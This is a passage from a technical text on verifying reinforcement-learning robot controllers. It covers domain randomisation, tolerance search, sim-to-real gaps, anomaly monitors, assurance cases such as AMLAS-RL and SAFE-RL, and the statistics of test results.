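| Streets with doorways | People appearing 1 to 5 m ahead | Street layouts absent from training |
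| No ice or snow | None | Whether the robot detects ice and stops |

The last row covers a condition outside the domain, because the weather can change during a trip.

Jenelten and colleagues made such a list for mountain-bike trails. Their program generated 1,000 stretches of trail, totalling more than 46 kilometres, from features such as roots, rocks, drops, waves and tight curves. The policy's behaviour on the real trail reflected details of the simulated terrain. It drove over a seesaw when it could have gone around, probably because simulated slopes usually filled the whole width of the trail.

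The list had gaps, however. Tall grass is soft enough to ride through, but the robot's map recorded it at full height, which made the path appear narrower or blocked. Training had not included such maps. The vegetation also changed between April and May, so the team had to record new footage and retrain the vision system. The operating domain for an outdoor machine should therefore specify dates as well as places.

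Combinations of conditions also need testing, since a policy may handle each condition separately but fail when they occur together. In *ParkourFormer* (2026), a humanoid robot attempted three arrangements of stairs, gaps and slopes that were absent from training, and succeeded in 20, 19 and 16 of 20 attempts. The obstacles were of familiar kinds, so testing them only one at a time could have missed the weakest result. The forest drone's wind tests used one tree, so they don't show how the drone would handle wind among clusters of trees.

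### Domain randomisation

Measurements never give the simulator exactly the right values. Domain randomisation deals with the remaining uncertainty by training the policy in many slightly different simulated worlds. The team first chooses a range for each uncertain quantity. At the start of a run, the program draws a value from each range, perhaps a pavement that gives 70% of normal friction, a robot 10% heavier than expected and a delay of 0.08 seconds. The policy then acts without being told these values. The program improves the policy on the pooled results and draws new values for the next runs. If $\xi$ is one set of values, $p$ the distribution they come from and $J(\pi;\xi)$ the policy's average return in that world, training looks for

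$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), policies trained with randomisation succeeded in over 90% of trials on a real excavator. When the main quantities were not randomised, the success rate stayed below 20%.

The loader's failed swing-ups with its arm above the training range suggest that ranges that are too narrow leave gaps in what a policy can handle. But all 11 trials with the arm just below that range succeeded, so a policy doesn't necessarily fail as soon as it leaves its training range.

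Training on too wide a range of conditions can make a policy slow. With one metre of sensing, the delivery robot can travel safely at 1.81 metres per second on dry pavement and 1.43 on wet pavement. If the team adds ice that reduces braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the safe speed drops to about 0.95. A policy that can't tell ice from dry pavement must drive at that speed everywhere, so its trips take about 90% longer than at the dry-pavement speed. A policy that receives a history of readings may be able to infer the surface from how the robot responds, and slow down only when necessary.

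Including a value in the range doesn't ensure that the policy learns to handle it. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range is of little use if the true value has almost no chance of being drawn. Suppose the program draws the braking rate from a bell curve centred on 2 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A rate of 1.2 or less then comes up in only about one run in 1,500, so the policy can earn a high average return even if it crashes on every wet street.

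*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states the usual condition for success, that the randomisation ranges contain the machine's true behaviour. Experiments suggest that meeting this condition isn't enough. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without randomisation and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges. Narrow ranges often helped, but widening them further could reduce the gain. Policies trained on the two widest sets didn't consistently do better than those trained on narrower ones, even though the widest sets overlapped with the shifted test conditions. These results show that wider ranges aren't reliably safer, but the tasks were simulated, so a robotics team can't use them to choose a width.

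Theory offers little help with the choice. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under randomisation assume a finite set of possible actions, while most robots can move at any speed or apply any force within a range.

It is sensible to measure what can be measured and then randomise the rest, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends for precise or demanding tasks. It also warns against implausible combinations of conditions, which can teach the policy the wrong lessons. A delivery robot, for example, shouldn't train on heavy rain with perfectly dry brakes. Another option is to start with narrow ranges and let the program widen each one whenever the policy performs well enough, which keeps early training manageable. The team still has to decide how wide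 the ranges can get.

### How far conditions can move before a requirement fails

Once the team has a policy, it can ask how much simulator error the policy can withstand. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A deviation $\delta$ is a set of changed system parameters, such as a heavier robot or weaker brakes, and $\delta_0$ is the set of expected values. The policy tolerates $\delta$ if no possible run under those parameters breaks the requirement. Its tolerance is the largest set of deviations that it tolerates.

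Suppose the delivery robot's policy starts braking 1.5 metres from an obstacle at 2 metres per second. With the expected delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops after 1.2 metres. If the delay doubles, it needs 1.4 metres. If braking weakens to 1.7 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.38 metres. The robot stops in time with either change alone, but with both it needs about 1.58 metres and hits the obstacle. A test that changes one parameter at a time would not reveal this collision.

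Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest deviation that the policy can't tolerate. Let $\Gamma(\delta)$ be the lowest satisfaction value of any run under $\delta$, which is negative if some run breaks the requirement. The search looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta - \delta_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Gamma(\delta) < 0$$

The search works in two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer simulates up to 100 runs under it, looking for the worst one. The upper layer uses that result to choose its next proposals, moving towards small deviations that still cause a violation. With 100 proposals, the search takes up to 10,000 simulated runs.

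Zhang and colleagues also added a shortcut that compares the worst run under a deviation with the worst run under expected conditions. In one example, a model car had to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit while the researchers altered how strongly it responded to steering and speed commands. Two deviations of similar size left almost the same safety margins, 0.130 and 0.125. But the car's path under the first deviation differed more from its normal path, which suggested that a violation was more likely in that direction.

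The search was tested on six simulated systems with learned controllers. The table gives the smallest harmful deviation found in three attempts, as a distance on a normalised scale. The one-layer search combines the size of the deviation and the safety margin into a single score.

| System | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with path comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
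| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found smaller deviations than the one-layer search wherever they could be compared, though the improvement for the water tank was tiny. Comparing paths helped on four systems and hurt on two. The lander's result shows the value of the two-layer search, because the one-layer search would not have revealed that a very small change could defeat the policy.

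A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the policy is safe. The search may also rank dangers badly, because Zhang and colleagues assume that smaller deviations are more likely. Rain can halve a pavement's friction in minutes, while a 5% change in the robot's weight may never happen. A team could replace their distance measure with one that reflects how often each change occurs.

A larger limitation is that the search can vary only the parameters included in the simulator. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, examined errors that ordinary parameters can't represent. They trained a simulated 100-kilogram humanoid with standard domain randomisation, varying quantities such as friction, weight and delay. In 2,048 simulated walks, it succeeded 94.1% of the time within its training ranges and 89.5%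 when they widened every range by 10%. When they added springs to the joints, which no training run had included, policies commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second either collapsed or made no progress.

Cha and colleagues' alternative adds extra forces to the joints during training. A small neural network with random coefficients calculates these forces from the robot's state, and the program draws new coefficients for each run. The network produces a greater variety of errors than a list of parameters can, though it doesn't imitate any particular fault. Policies trained this way succeeded in 98.4% of the walks with widened ranges. With the springs in the joints, they reached 0.36 metres per second, which still meant losing more than half their speed. On a normal laboratory floor, the real robot tracked its commands about equally well with either kind of training. On a thick gym mat, every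 policy trained with the random forces stayed up, while all those trained with standard randomisation fell. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one robot and one mat.

### Transfers to real machines

To measure the sim-to-real gap, a team needs to test the same policy on the same task in simulation and in reality. Jenelten and colleagues did this with the course of ramp and stairs, using cameras around the room to locate the robot so that errors in its own vision couldn't affect the result. The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. If its real success rate were also 99%, two or more failures in ten runs would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the gap is almost certainly real. Its size is much less certain, because the real failure rate could be as high as 51% by the calculation used for the forest drone. The result also came after months of adjusting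 the track and the randomisation.

A separate policy that used the robot's own sensors completed 130 laps in a row on a flat indoor circuit. It averaged 6.85 seconds per lap, compared with 6.1 in simulation. Judged by this test alone, the robot would have seemed reliable.

The same policy did much worse outdoors. The team made 79 runs on a trail almost a kilometre long and analysed those from three of the four test days. Two runs ended with the robot balancing in place, and the other 67 ended in failure:

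| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Left the trail | 23 |
| Wheels slipped | 20 |
| Hit a narrow obstacle, such as a root or thin trunk | 14 |
| Map showed the path ahead wrongly | 10 |

Jenelten and colleagues report that the robot covered every section of the trail, which is true of six runs selected from the 79. In simulation, the policy completed 91% of the hardest artificial trails, each 36 metres long. At that success rate, the median real run should have covered about 260 metres, but it covered about 74. The artificial trails may have been easier, so the simulator's error may not explain the whole shortfall. Still, the result shows that a 91% success rate on short tests may be a poor guide to performance on a long journey.

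They conclude that most failures came from things the robot could not perceive. The last two rows account for only 24 of the 67 failures, so the conclusion holds only if most of the slips on gravel also count as failures of perception. If they are right, better sensors would help more than further randomisation of weight and friction, and the team would have to return to the concept stage.

Testing in a second simulator can reveal part of the gap between simulation and reality before anyone risks a real robot. In *HierKick* (2026), a soccer robot succeeded in 95.2% of trials in its training simulator, 89.8% in a second simulator and 80.0% in reality. The second simulator revealed about a third of the total drop. *HierKick* attributes the rest to factors such as the friction of the turf and the way the ball bounced.

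### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A machine will eventually meet something that its makers left out of training. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise this while the machine is running. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for a humanoid robot that checks its sensor readings 50 times a second. A neural network learns from simulation what normal readings look like. For each reading $o_{t,i}$, it gives a probability, and the monitor calculates a surprise value

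$$\ell_{t,i} = -\log p(o_{t,i})$$

The alarm sounds if any single reading is far above the highest seen in normal operation, or if the average of all readings is unusually high. Checking each reading matters because a fault in one motor can disappear in an average over dozens of sensors.

Munn and colleagues set the thresholds with three one-minute runs of the real robot, then tested the monitor on 78 others. In 63 of these, they introduced a problem such as a push, an extra load or a motor failure. The monitor and a simple check on the range of each reading together caught 56 of the 63 problems and gave one false alarm in the 15 normal runs. The best of the older methods they tested on all the runs caught 18 problems.

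When problems are rare, a rate of one false alarm in 15 runs can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 1,000 trips a day, 10 of which involve a real problem. If the monitor performed as it did on the humanoid, it would catch about 9 of those problems and give about 66 false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and can train operators to ignore alerts. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms, but Munn and colleagues acknowledge that it also means more real problems are detected late or missed.

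The same trade-off appears in electricity networks. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller that hands over to a conventional optimiser when it is too uncertain. In tests on unfamiliar conditions, handing over in 75.8% of runs removed 94.0% of the extra safety cost in critical states, and handing over in 61.5% removed 88.0%.

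A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can't replace a safety filter that checks distances, because it doesn't measure danger. It may raise an alarm over a pedestrian in a carnival costume who is standing well out of the way, and it may miss a child running towards the robot if the sensor readings look ordinary until it is too late to stop.

An alarm only helps if the machine has a safe way to respond. Munn and colleagues' robot could stop, fall in a controlled way or try to recover its balance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a learned controller that hands over to a safety controller through a simplex switch. A delivery robot crossing a tram line should continue to the kerb rather than brake. The alarm's delay also adds to the stopping distance. At 1.81 metres per second, a robot travels another 0.9 metres if the alarm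 takes half a second to sound.

### Which simulator faults can be found when

A team can find some faults without a physical machine. Jenelten and colleagues knew from simulation that narrow slalom poles did not appear in the policy's map of the terrain. They did not fix this because the slalom section of the real trail had been rebuilt, but narrow obstacles still caused 14 of the 67 outdoor failures. A team could look for this fault before training by placing a thin pole in the simulator and checking whether the policy's inputs change.

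Finding other faults takes physical measurements but no trained policy. Lorentz and colleagues sent the loader the same commands with its wheels on the ground and in the air. The wheel speeds were almost identical, so the team could leave the load on the wheels out of its model of the drive.

| What the team has | Faults it can find |
|---|---|
| Simulator only | Wrong units, missing delays, obstacles the sensors can't show, gaps between the operating domain and the training conditions, disagreement with a second simulator |
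| Machine without a policy | Wrong weight or balance, slow motors, sensor errors, braking on different surfaces |
| Machine with a policy | Errors in situations that only the policy reaches, damage from behaviour that looked harmless in simulation |

The monitor can help with the last row. If Munn and colleagues set the monitor's thresholds from simulated data, it shows where the real robot differs from the simulated one. During installation, it revealed that the wrist motors had the wrong control settings.

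Data from the machine can also correct the simulator, but only if the policy works well enough to produce useful data. After training their first balancing policy, Lorentz and colleagues recorded 20 minutes of the loader balancing and used the data to improve their model slightly. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a humanoid that fell every time it tried to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, and adding data from the falls didn't help because the robot could fall in so many ways. The researchers could not find changes to the simulator that reproduced the problem, so they had no corrected simulator for training a better policy.

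## Planning the safety evidence before training

Somebody has to decide whether test results from a simulator or a real machine, such as a collision rate of 5%, justify putting the machine among people. The forest drone's tests showed why a team should set pass marks before testing. Before the first training run, the team can also write down what it intends to claim about the machine and which results would support that claim.

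### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many engineers call it a safety case. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, notes that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents.

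The argument starts from one overall claim. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that version 3 of the policy, on a robot limited to 1.4 metres per second, can deliver meals on dry and wet pavements with a collision on at most one trip in 1,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim identify the versions of the system and the model, the tasks, the operating domain, who has authority over the machine, and how much risk is acceptable. These details determine which evidence counts. For example, tests of version 2 don't support a claim about version 3 unless someone shows that the change between them made no difference.

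The team then divides the overall claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Earliest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop before any fixed obstacle it detects | Stopping-distance calculation and brake tests | Braking of at least 1.2 m/s²; detection from 1 m | Before training |
| A remote operator can stop the robot | Timed trials over the radio link | Video delay of at most 0.2 s | Before training |
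| The policy collides on at most one trip in 1,000 | Simulated trips, then supervised real ones | The simulator matches the real sensors and motors | After training |

The team can draft most of this table before training the policy, and doing so early shows what they still have to build. For example, the operator trials need a radio link that someone has to install.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that evidence depends on, and updating the case while the system is in use. Suppose a later brake test on wet leaves measures a deceleration of only 1.0 metres per second squared. The robot would need 1.12 metres to stop from 1.4 metres per second, so the claim about fixed obstacles no longer holds. The operator trials are still valid evidence, and the team knows which part of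 the argument to repair.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues, at the University of York, propose a procedure for building such a case alongside an RL controller. They adapted it from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples such as photographs of pedestrians. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

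| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the RL component | Safety requirements for the RL component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements from stage 1 | Requirements in a form that RL engineers can use |
| 3. Data management | RL safety requirements | Data requirements with a justification; training plan; internal test plan; verification plan |
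| 4. Model learning | RL safety requirements; training plan; internal test plan | The policy; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | RL safety requirements; verification plan; the policy | Verification results and log |
| 6. Model deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings; the policy; operational scenarios | Results of tests on the whole system; log of erroneous behaviour |

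At each stage, the team also fills in a template argument with the evidence it has collected, so it builds the assurance case alongside the controller. The policy first appears in stage 4, after the team has written the requirements, the training plan and both sets of tests.

AMLAS-RL assumes that the system safety requirements entering stage 1 are correct, and leaves the evidence for that to the wider safety case. If the hazard analysis missed a hazard, the remaining stages could all succeed without anyone noticing the omission.

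Stage 2 changes the requirements less for an RL controller than for an image classifier. With a classifier, engineers have to translate a requirement such as "don't hit pedestrians" into acceptable rates of missed and false detections. An RL controller acts directly on the machine, and a single action is seldom safe or unsafe by itself, so Imrie and colleagues judge whole sequences of actions. The vehicle's requirements can therefore largely apply to the controller too.

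Stage 3 needed the largest change because RL has no fixed dataset to inspect; the simulator generates the data as the policy acts in it. Imrie and colleagues keep the four properties that AMLAS requires of a dataset (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) and apply them to the simulator and the training plan. For the delivery robot, relevance would mean simulated range readings look like real ones, and accuracy would mean simulated brakes behave like real brakes. Balance would mean the policy encounters doorways often enough to learn about them. Completeness would mean the simulator includes every type of street in the operating domain.

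Stages 3 and 4 overlap, as Imrie and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers write the reward in stage 4, but it influences which states the policy visits during training, and so changes the data that stage 3 was supposed to settle. For example, a heavy penalty for being near obstacles might leave the policy with little experience of getting away from them.

In stage 6, the team tests the complete machine. A navigation policy might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which would meet the requirements for reaching the destination but could endanger the load. The error log has to record sequences of events, because the action that caused a crash may have come several steps before it. If engineers can trace a crash to a particular action in a particular state, they may be able to add a safety filter that overrides the action in that state.

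### Tests that the developers cannot see

An independent team writes the verification plan in stage 3. The developers write and use the internal test plan, but they have no access to the verification plan while they build the policy.

One reason for a second set of tests is that a policy can pass the first by chance. AMLAS-RL allows developers to train several candidate policies and submit the best one. Suppose the requirement is success in 60% of missions, and developers train ten policies that each have a true success rate of 58%. Each has about an 11% chance of reaching 60% in 1,000 test runs, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 67%. If a separate team then tests the chosen policy in 500 new runs, the team will reject it about four times in five.

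Fresh runs of the same test don't require secrecy, which is meant to stop developers from tuning the policy to the test, deliberately or not. If they know that the verification team will start the vehicle near an obstacle on its left, they can train the policy on that situation until it passes, but the policy may still fail when the obstacle is on the right.

If the verification team suspects that starts near obstacles are dangerous, it should tell the developers, because hiding a known danger from the people training the policy makes the policy worse. AMLAS-RL allows for this, since both teams work from the same safety and data requirements. Those requirements should state the danger ("the vehicle may start close to an obstacle"), and the verification team should keep only the specific test cases secret.

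### The vehicle's plans and results

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on their simulated delivery vehicle. The requirement to reach the destination in at least 60% of missions came from knowledge of the task. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones came from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a design by asking what would happen if each part did too much, too little or the wrong thing. The 10% limit on collisions reflects the danger to operators who must retrieve a damaged vehicle.

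The developers planned to place the vehicle, destination, obstacle and unsafe zones at random in each training run. A run could last 500 steps, twice what the energy supply would allow in use, so that the policy would explore more. They planned 500 runs at first and recorded arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones as well as the reward, because a rising reward might not mean safer driving. For internal testing, they planned 1,000 random missions.

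Besides its 500 random missions and 250 starts near the obstacle, the verification team planned to build a mathematical model from 5,000 more missions. The ranges in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| Measure and requirement | Internal tests, 1,000 runs | Random verification, 500 runs | Starts near the obstacle, 250 runs | Mathematical model |
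|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination: at least 60% | 60.2% (57–63%) | 60.8% (57–65%) | 57.6% (51–64%) | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones: limit of 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided: at most 10% | 7.56% (6–9%) | 5.4% (3–7%) | 7.6% (4–11%) | 5.8% |

The developers concluded from their own results that the policy had passed, and handed it over. Results from the random verification tests and the model supported that conclusion, but results from tests that started near the obstacle did not. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. They report no second round, so the example shows how the method finds a weakness but not whether it leads to a better policy.

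A second round would also need a new hidden test, because the developers would now know about the starts near the obstacle. They should train on such starts, but passing the same 250 missions afterwards would be weaker evidence than a first-time pass would be. For the new test, the verification team could change the distance, the direction or the position of the nearest unsafe zone.

The published percentages also imply that about 32% of the internal test missions ended neither at the destination nor in a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. All three requirements permit this failure rate. The successful missions took only 89 steps on average and finished with 161 of 250 units of energy left. If the vehicle were merely slow, it would more often have arrived with little energy to spare. The figures suggest that it sometimes got stuck or circled, and a team should look at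 recordings of the missions in which it ran out of energy before training again.

The collision figure also needs checking, since 7.56% of 1,000 runs would be 75.6 collisions. Publishing counts along with percentages would make such errors easier to find.

### How much a test score can prove

A success rate measured in a limited number of runs differs by chance from the policy's true rate. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of independent runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

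$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 60.2% of 1,000 runs, this gives $0.602 \pm 0.030$, or roughly 57% to 63%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The internal tests are therefore compatible with a policy that meets the requirement and with one that misses it by three percentage points.

The success rate near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since its interval also includes 60%. The 7.6% collision rate there appears to pass, but its interval extends to 11%.

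Including a confidence level in the requirement can settle such cases in advance. Suppose the requirement is "The tests must show with 95% confidence that the vehicle reaches its destination in at least 60% of missions." In 1,000 runs, the vehicle would then need about 626 successes, rather than the 600 needed under the simple threshold. With 602, it would have failed the internal test. This wording puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the policy, and an inconclusive result no longer counts as a pass.

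The team also has to choose the number of runs, which depends on how far it expects the policy to exceed the requirement. A policy with a true success rate of 62% needs about 3,700 runs to have an 80% chance of passing this test. At 65% it needs about 580, and at 70% about 140. In simulation, 3,700 runs may take an evening. On a pavement, at ten minutes each, they would take more than 600 hours, so it may be quicker to train a better policy than to show that a marginal one is good enough.

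Showing that an accident is rare takes far more runs. By the calculation used for the forest drone, the accident rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ after $n$ runs without an accident. The delivery robot would need 3,000 trips in a row without a collision to support a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips. *Intelligent Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Interactive Environments* (Yuan, 2024) cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as reliable as human drivers. By the same rule, that distance would support a limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

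No delivery company could test for serious injuries this way before release, because a limit of one per 100,000 deliveries would require 300,000 deliveries without one, or 50,000 hours of driving. The argument that the robot meets such a limit has to rest mainly on its weight, top speed, bumper and brakes, whose effects engineers can calculate and measure separately. A team that drafts its assurance case at the concept stage can discover this while it can still change those features.

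### Averages, maximums and the unit of a requirement

Imrie and colleagues' second requirement is that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". They compare this limit with an average of 15.94 steps per mission, but many of the 1,000 missions could still have exceeded it. The average would be the same if 900 missions spent 10 steps each in unsafe zones and the other 100 spent 69.4 steps on average. As many as 759 missions could have exceeded the limit if each spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent almost none.

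The developers had recorded the time for each mission, so they had the data to count the violations, but they would have needed a requirement to do so.

The sentence also doesn't specify whether the 20 steps are a total. According to the HAZOP, the cargo is at risk from around 20 cumulative steps, but "longer than 20 timesteps" could also describe a single visit. A vehicle that entered unsafe zones five times for 15 steps each would exceed the cumulative limit with a total of 75 steps, even though no single visit exceeded 20.

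A third gap is that the requirement doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average over all missions or separately to those that start near an obstacle. Suppose a tenth of real missions start near an obstacle and the rest resemble the random tests. The average time in unsafe zones would then be about 16.3 steps, well within the limit, so the vehicle failed only if the limit applies separately to starts near obstacles. For a pavement robot, the limit should usually apply separately, because a good record on empty streets doesn't protect the people outside a school.

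A better version would be: "In at least 95% of missions, the vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in total in unsafe zones. The tests must show this with 95% confidence, for random starts and for starts within 0.3 metres of an obstacle." To pass a test of 1,000 missions of either kind, the vehicle could exceed the limit in no more than 38. The 95% is an illustration, and the people responsible for the cargo would have to choose the real figure.

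### Checking a model of the vehicle

The verification team also used model checking, in which a program calculates the probability of an outcome from a mathematical description of the system. The description here is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Each state records the vehicle's remaining energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and a number $m$ for the stage of its journey: 0 outside the unsafe zones, 1 inside one, 2 after a collision and 3 at the destination. The team estimated the probabilities from counts in 5,000 simulated missions.

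In the notation of temporal logic, the requirements for arriving and for avoiding collisions are

$$P[\Diamond\,(m=3)] \ge 0.6, \qquad P[\Diamond\,(m=2)] \le 0.1$$

where the diamond means "at some point in the mission". The published formulas swap the two numbers, so that, read literally, they demand a collision in at least 60% of missions. The published formula for the reward has a similar slip, because it subtracts negative costs and would pay the vehicle 10 units for each collision. Both errors are probably confined to the text, since the model's results match the tests and a vehicle that earned 10 units per crash would surely have crashed more often. But a team could make the same mistakes in its code. It can catch them before training by writing two short missions by hand, one that ends at the destination and one that ends in a crash, and checking that every formula gives the right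 verdict on each.

The model's results come from the same policy, simulator and kind of random starts as the 500 verification missions, so they are not independent confirmation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence. Imrie and colleagues assume for their example that the simulator captures the vehicle "perfectly". If a real vehicle's wheels slipped and the simulated ones didn't, all four columns of results would be wrong in the same direction. Even the 5,000 missions leave some doubt about whether the vehicle meets the arrival requirement. If it reached its destination in 60.4% of them, the interval would run from 59.0% to 61.8%.

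If each state in the model also recorded the number of steps already spent in unsafe zones, model checking could calculate the probability of exceeding 20, which the averages can't provide. Imrie and colleagues instead used the model to calculate another average, 17.52 steps. They also suggest that building a model is useful even when it can't show whether a requirement is met, because it makes the team explore the problem and may help explain the policy's behaviour.

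### A safety case for a finished controller

Sivakumar's safety case is an example of the evidence coming first. It covers a controller that Yuan had helped develop for the Quanser QCar, a small model car. The controller, trained by RL, drives the car across a four-way junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars cross. It must infer from laser readings whether the other drivers are cautious or aggressive.

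Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis, then applied three of the six AMLAS stages: scoping, safety requirements and deployment. The controller was already trained and running, so Sivakumar left out data management, learning and verification. The finished case has ten documents and three arguments, and relies on simulation and hardware results that predate the requirements.

One of those requirements is that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. Yuan reports a success rate of 96.2% in 1,000 simulated tests. Sivakumar may have taken the threshold from this result, and a threshold set just below a known result can't test anything. The result's 95% confidence interval also runs from about 95.0% to 97.4%, so the tests don't establish statistically that the car meets the requirement.

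A worse problem is that the 96.2% success rate reflects two kinds of failure. In Yuan's tests, the car collided 0.3% of the time and got stuck in a deadlock, in which cars wait for each other indefinitely, 3.5% of the time. Sivakumar's requirement covers only collisions, so it would permit them in 4% of crossings, about 13 times the rate Yuan measured. Someone who wrote the requirement without seeing a combined success rate first would probably have set separate limits for collisions and for waiting too long.

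Another requirement is that the car must do at least 2% better than an earlier controller, whose success rate Yuan gives as 94% to 95%. The improvement is between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points, so the car meets the requirement only if the earlier rate is taken as 94%. Yuan notes that the earlier study used a simpler encounter between two cars and ignored sensor noise, so the two rates are for different tasks.

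Another requirement, that the car perform "as expected" in all situations within the operating domain, has no pass mark. The hazard analysis also includes a goal of preventing unintended acceleration, but neither of the two system requirements that follow addresses it directly. One requires the car to slow down when it detects a likely collision, and the other forbids it to cross while another car is in the way. A team that found these gaps before training could have added a test, such as injecting a false motor command.

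A safety case written late still has uses. Sivakumar wanted to give researchers a complete public example, because companies tend to keep their safety cases confidential. A company that buys a finished controller cannot return to an earlier stage, but it can set its own thresholds before looking at the supplier's results and commission new tests against them. Sivakumar also planned a third phase, which would trace the effects of later changes to the controller through the safety case, but did not carry it out.

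### Questions that ask for evidence

A full assurance case takes time. An earlier project cited by Sivakumar, on a learned system that brakes for pedestrians, lasted about two years. Dearstyne and colleagues propose a lighter alternative, a set of questions called SAFE-RL (Safety and Accountability Framework for Evaluating Reinforcement Learning).

The framework has three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management, and human control. These are divided into ten subgoals and then into questions, each of which requires evidence. A developer can choose from listed forms of evidence or write a justification. The counts in the table of subgoals add up to 17 questions. The paper also counts questions by dimension of trustworthiness (7 for robustness, 6 for generalisation, 10 for safety and 4 for transparency). Those counts add up to 27, presumably because some questions belong to more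 than one dimension.

Dearstyne and colleagues use questions because an ordinary assurance case may reinforce its writers' bias, since they start from the claim that the system is safe and look for support. Answering a question such as "How does a person take control?" can reveal a weakness. Developers can still give reassuring answers, so the benefit depends on whether someone checks the evidence.

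Three people with RL experience reviewed drafts of the framework, and comments from two of them led to five new questions. All three then applied the framework to their own projects: keeping drones away from obstacles and each other, planning drone routes to save battery, and controlling small ground vehicles. Two of the three were co-authors of the paper.

The three reviewers' answers about unfamiliar conditions show that these questions can uncover gaps in a plan. The reviewer working on drone separation would measure how far incoming readings lie from those seen in training and set alerts on individual values. The reviewer working on battery use wrote, "I don't have a complete answer for this", and assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. The third reviewer described an algorithm for detecting an adversary but did not say what the vehicle would do in unfamiliar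 weather or terrain.

An incomplete answer is useful if the team can still act on it. Before choosing the drone's hardware, the team could turn the assumption about anomaly detection into a requirement for sensors and computing power. If it waits until after training, it might find that the drone has neither.

This is weak evidence for the framework. Dearstyne and colleagues presented SAFE-RL as a conference poster with a three-minute talk, and the paper includes the three reviewers' answers to only two of the questions. Nobody compared projects that used SAFE-RL with projects that didn't, or counted hazards, failures or accidents. The answers show that the questions can expose a gap in a plan, but they don't show that anyone then closed it.

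The other published question is whether the system highlights important states for the person overseeing it. The two drone reviewers described displays of proposed paths, with separation distances or estimates of confidence and risk. The reviewer with the ground vehicles marked the question as not applicable, because only the people training the vehicles would oversee them after deployment. At the concept stage, that answer would give the team a reason to ask whether somebody else should oversee the vehicles, and to leave room for a camera and a radio.

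## What law and technical standards require at the design stage

Some of a team's design decisions about a robot must meet legal requirements. From 20 January 2027, the main safety law for most robots sold in Europe will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006.

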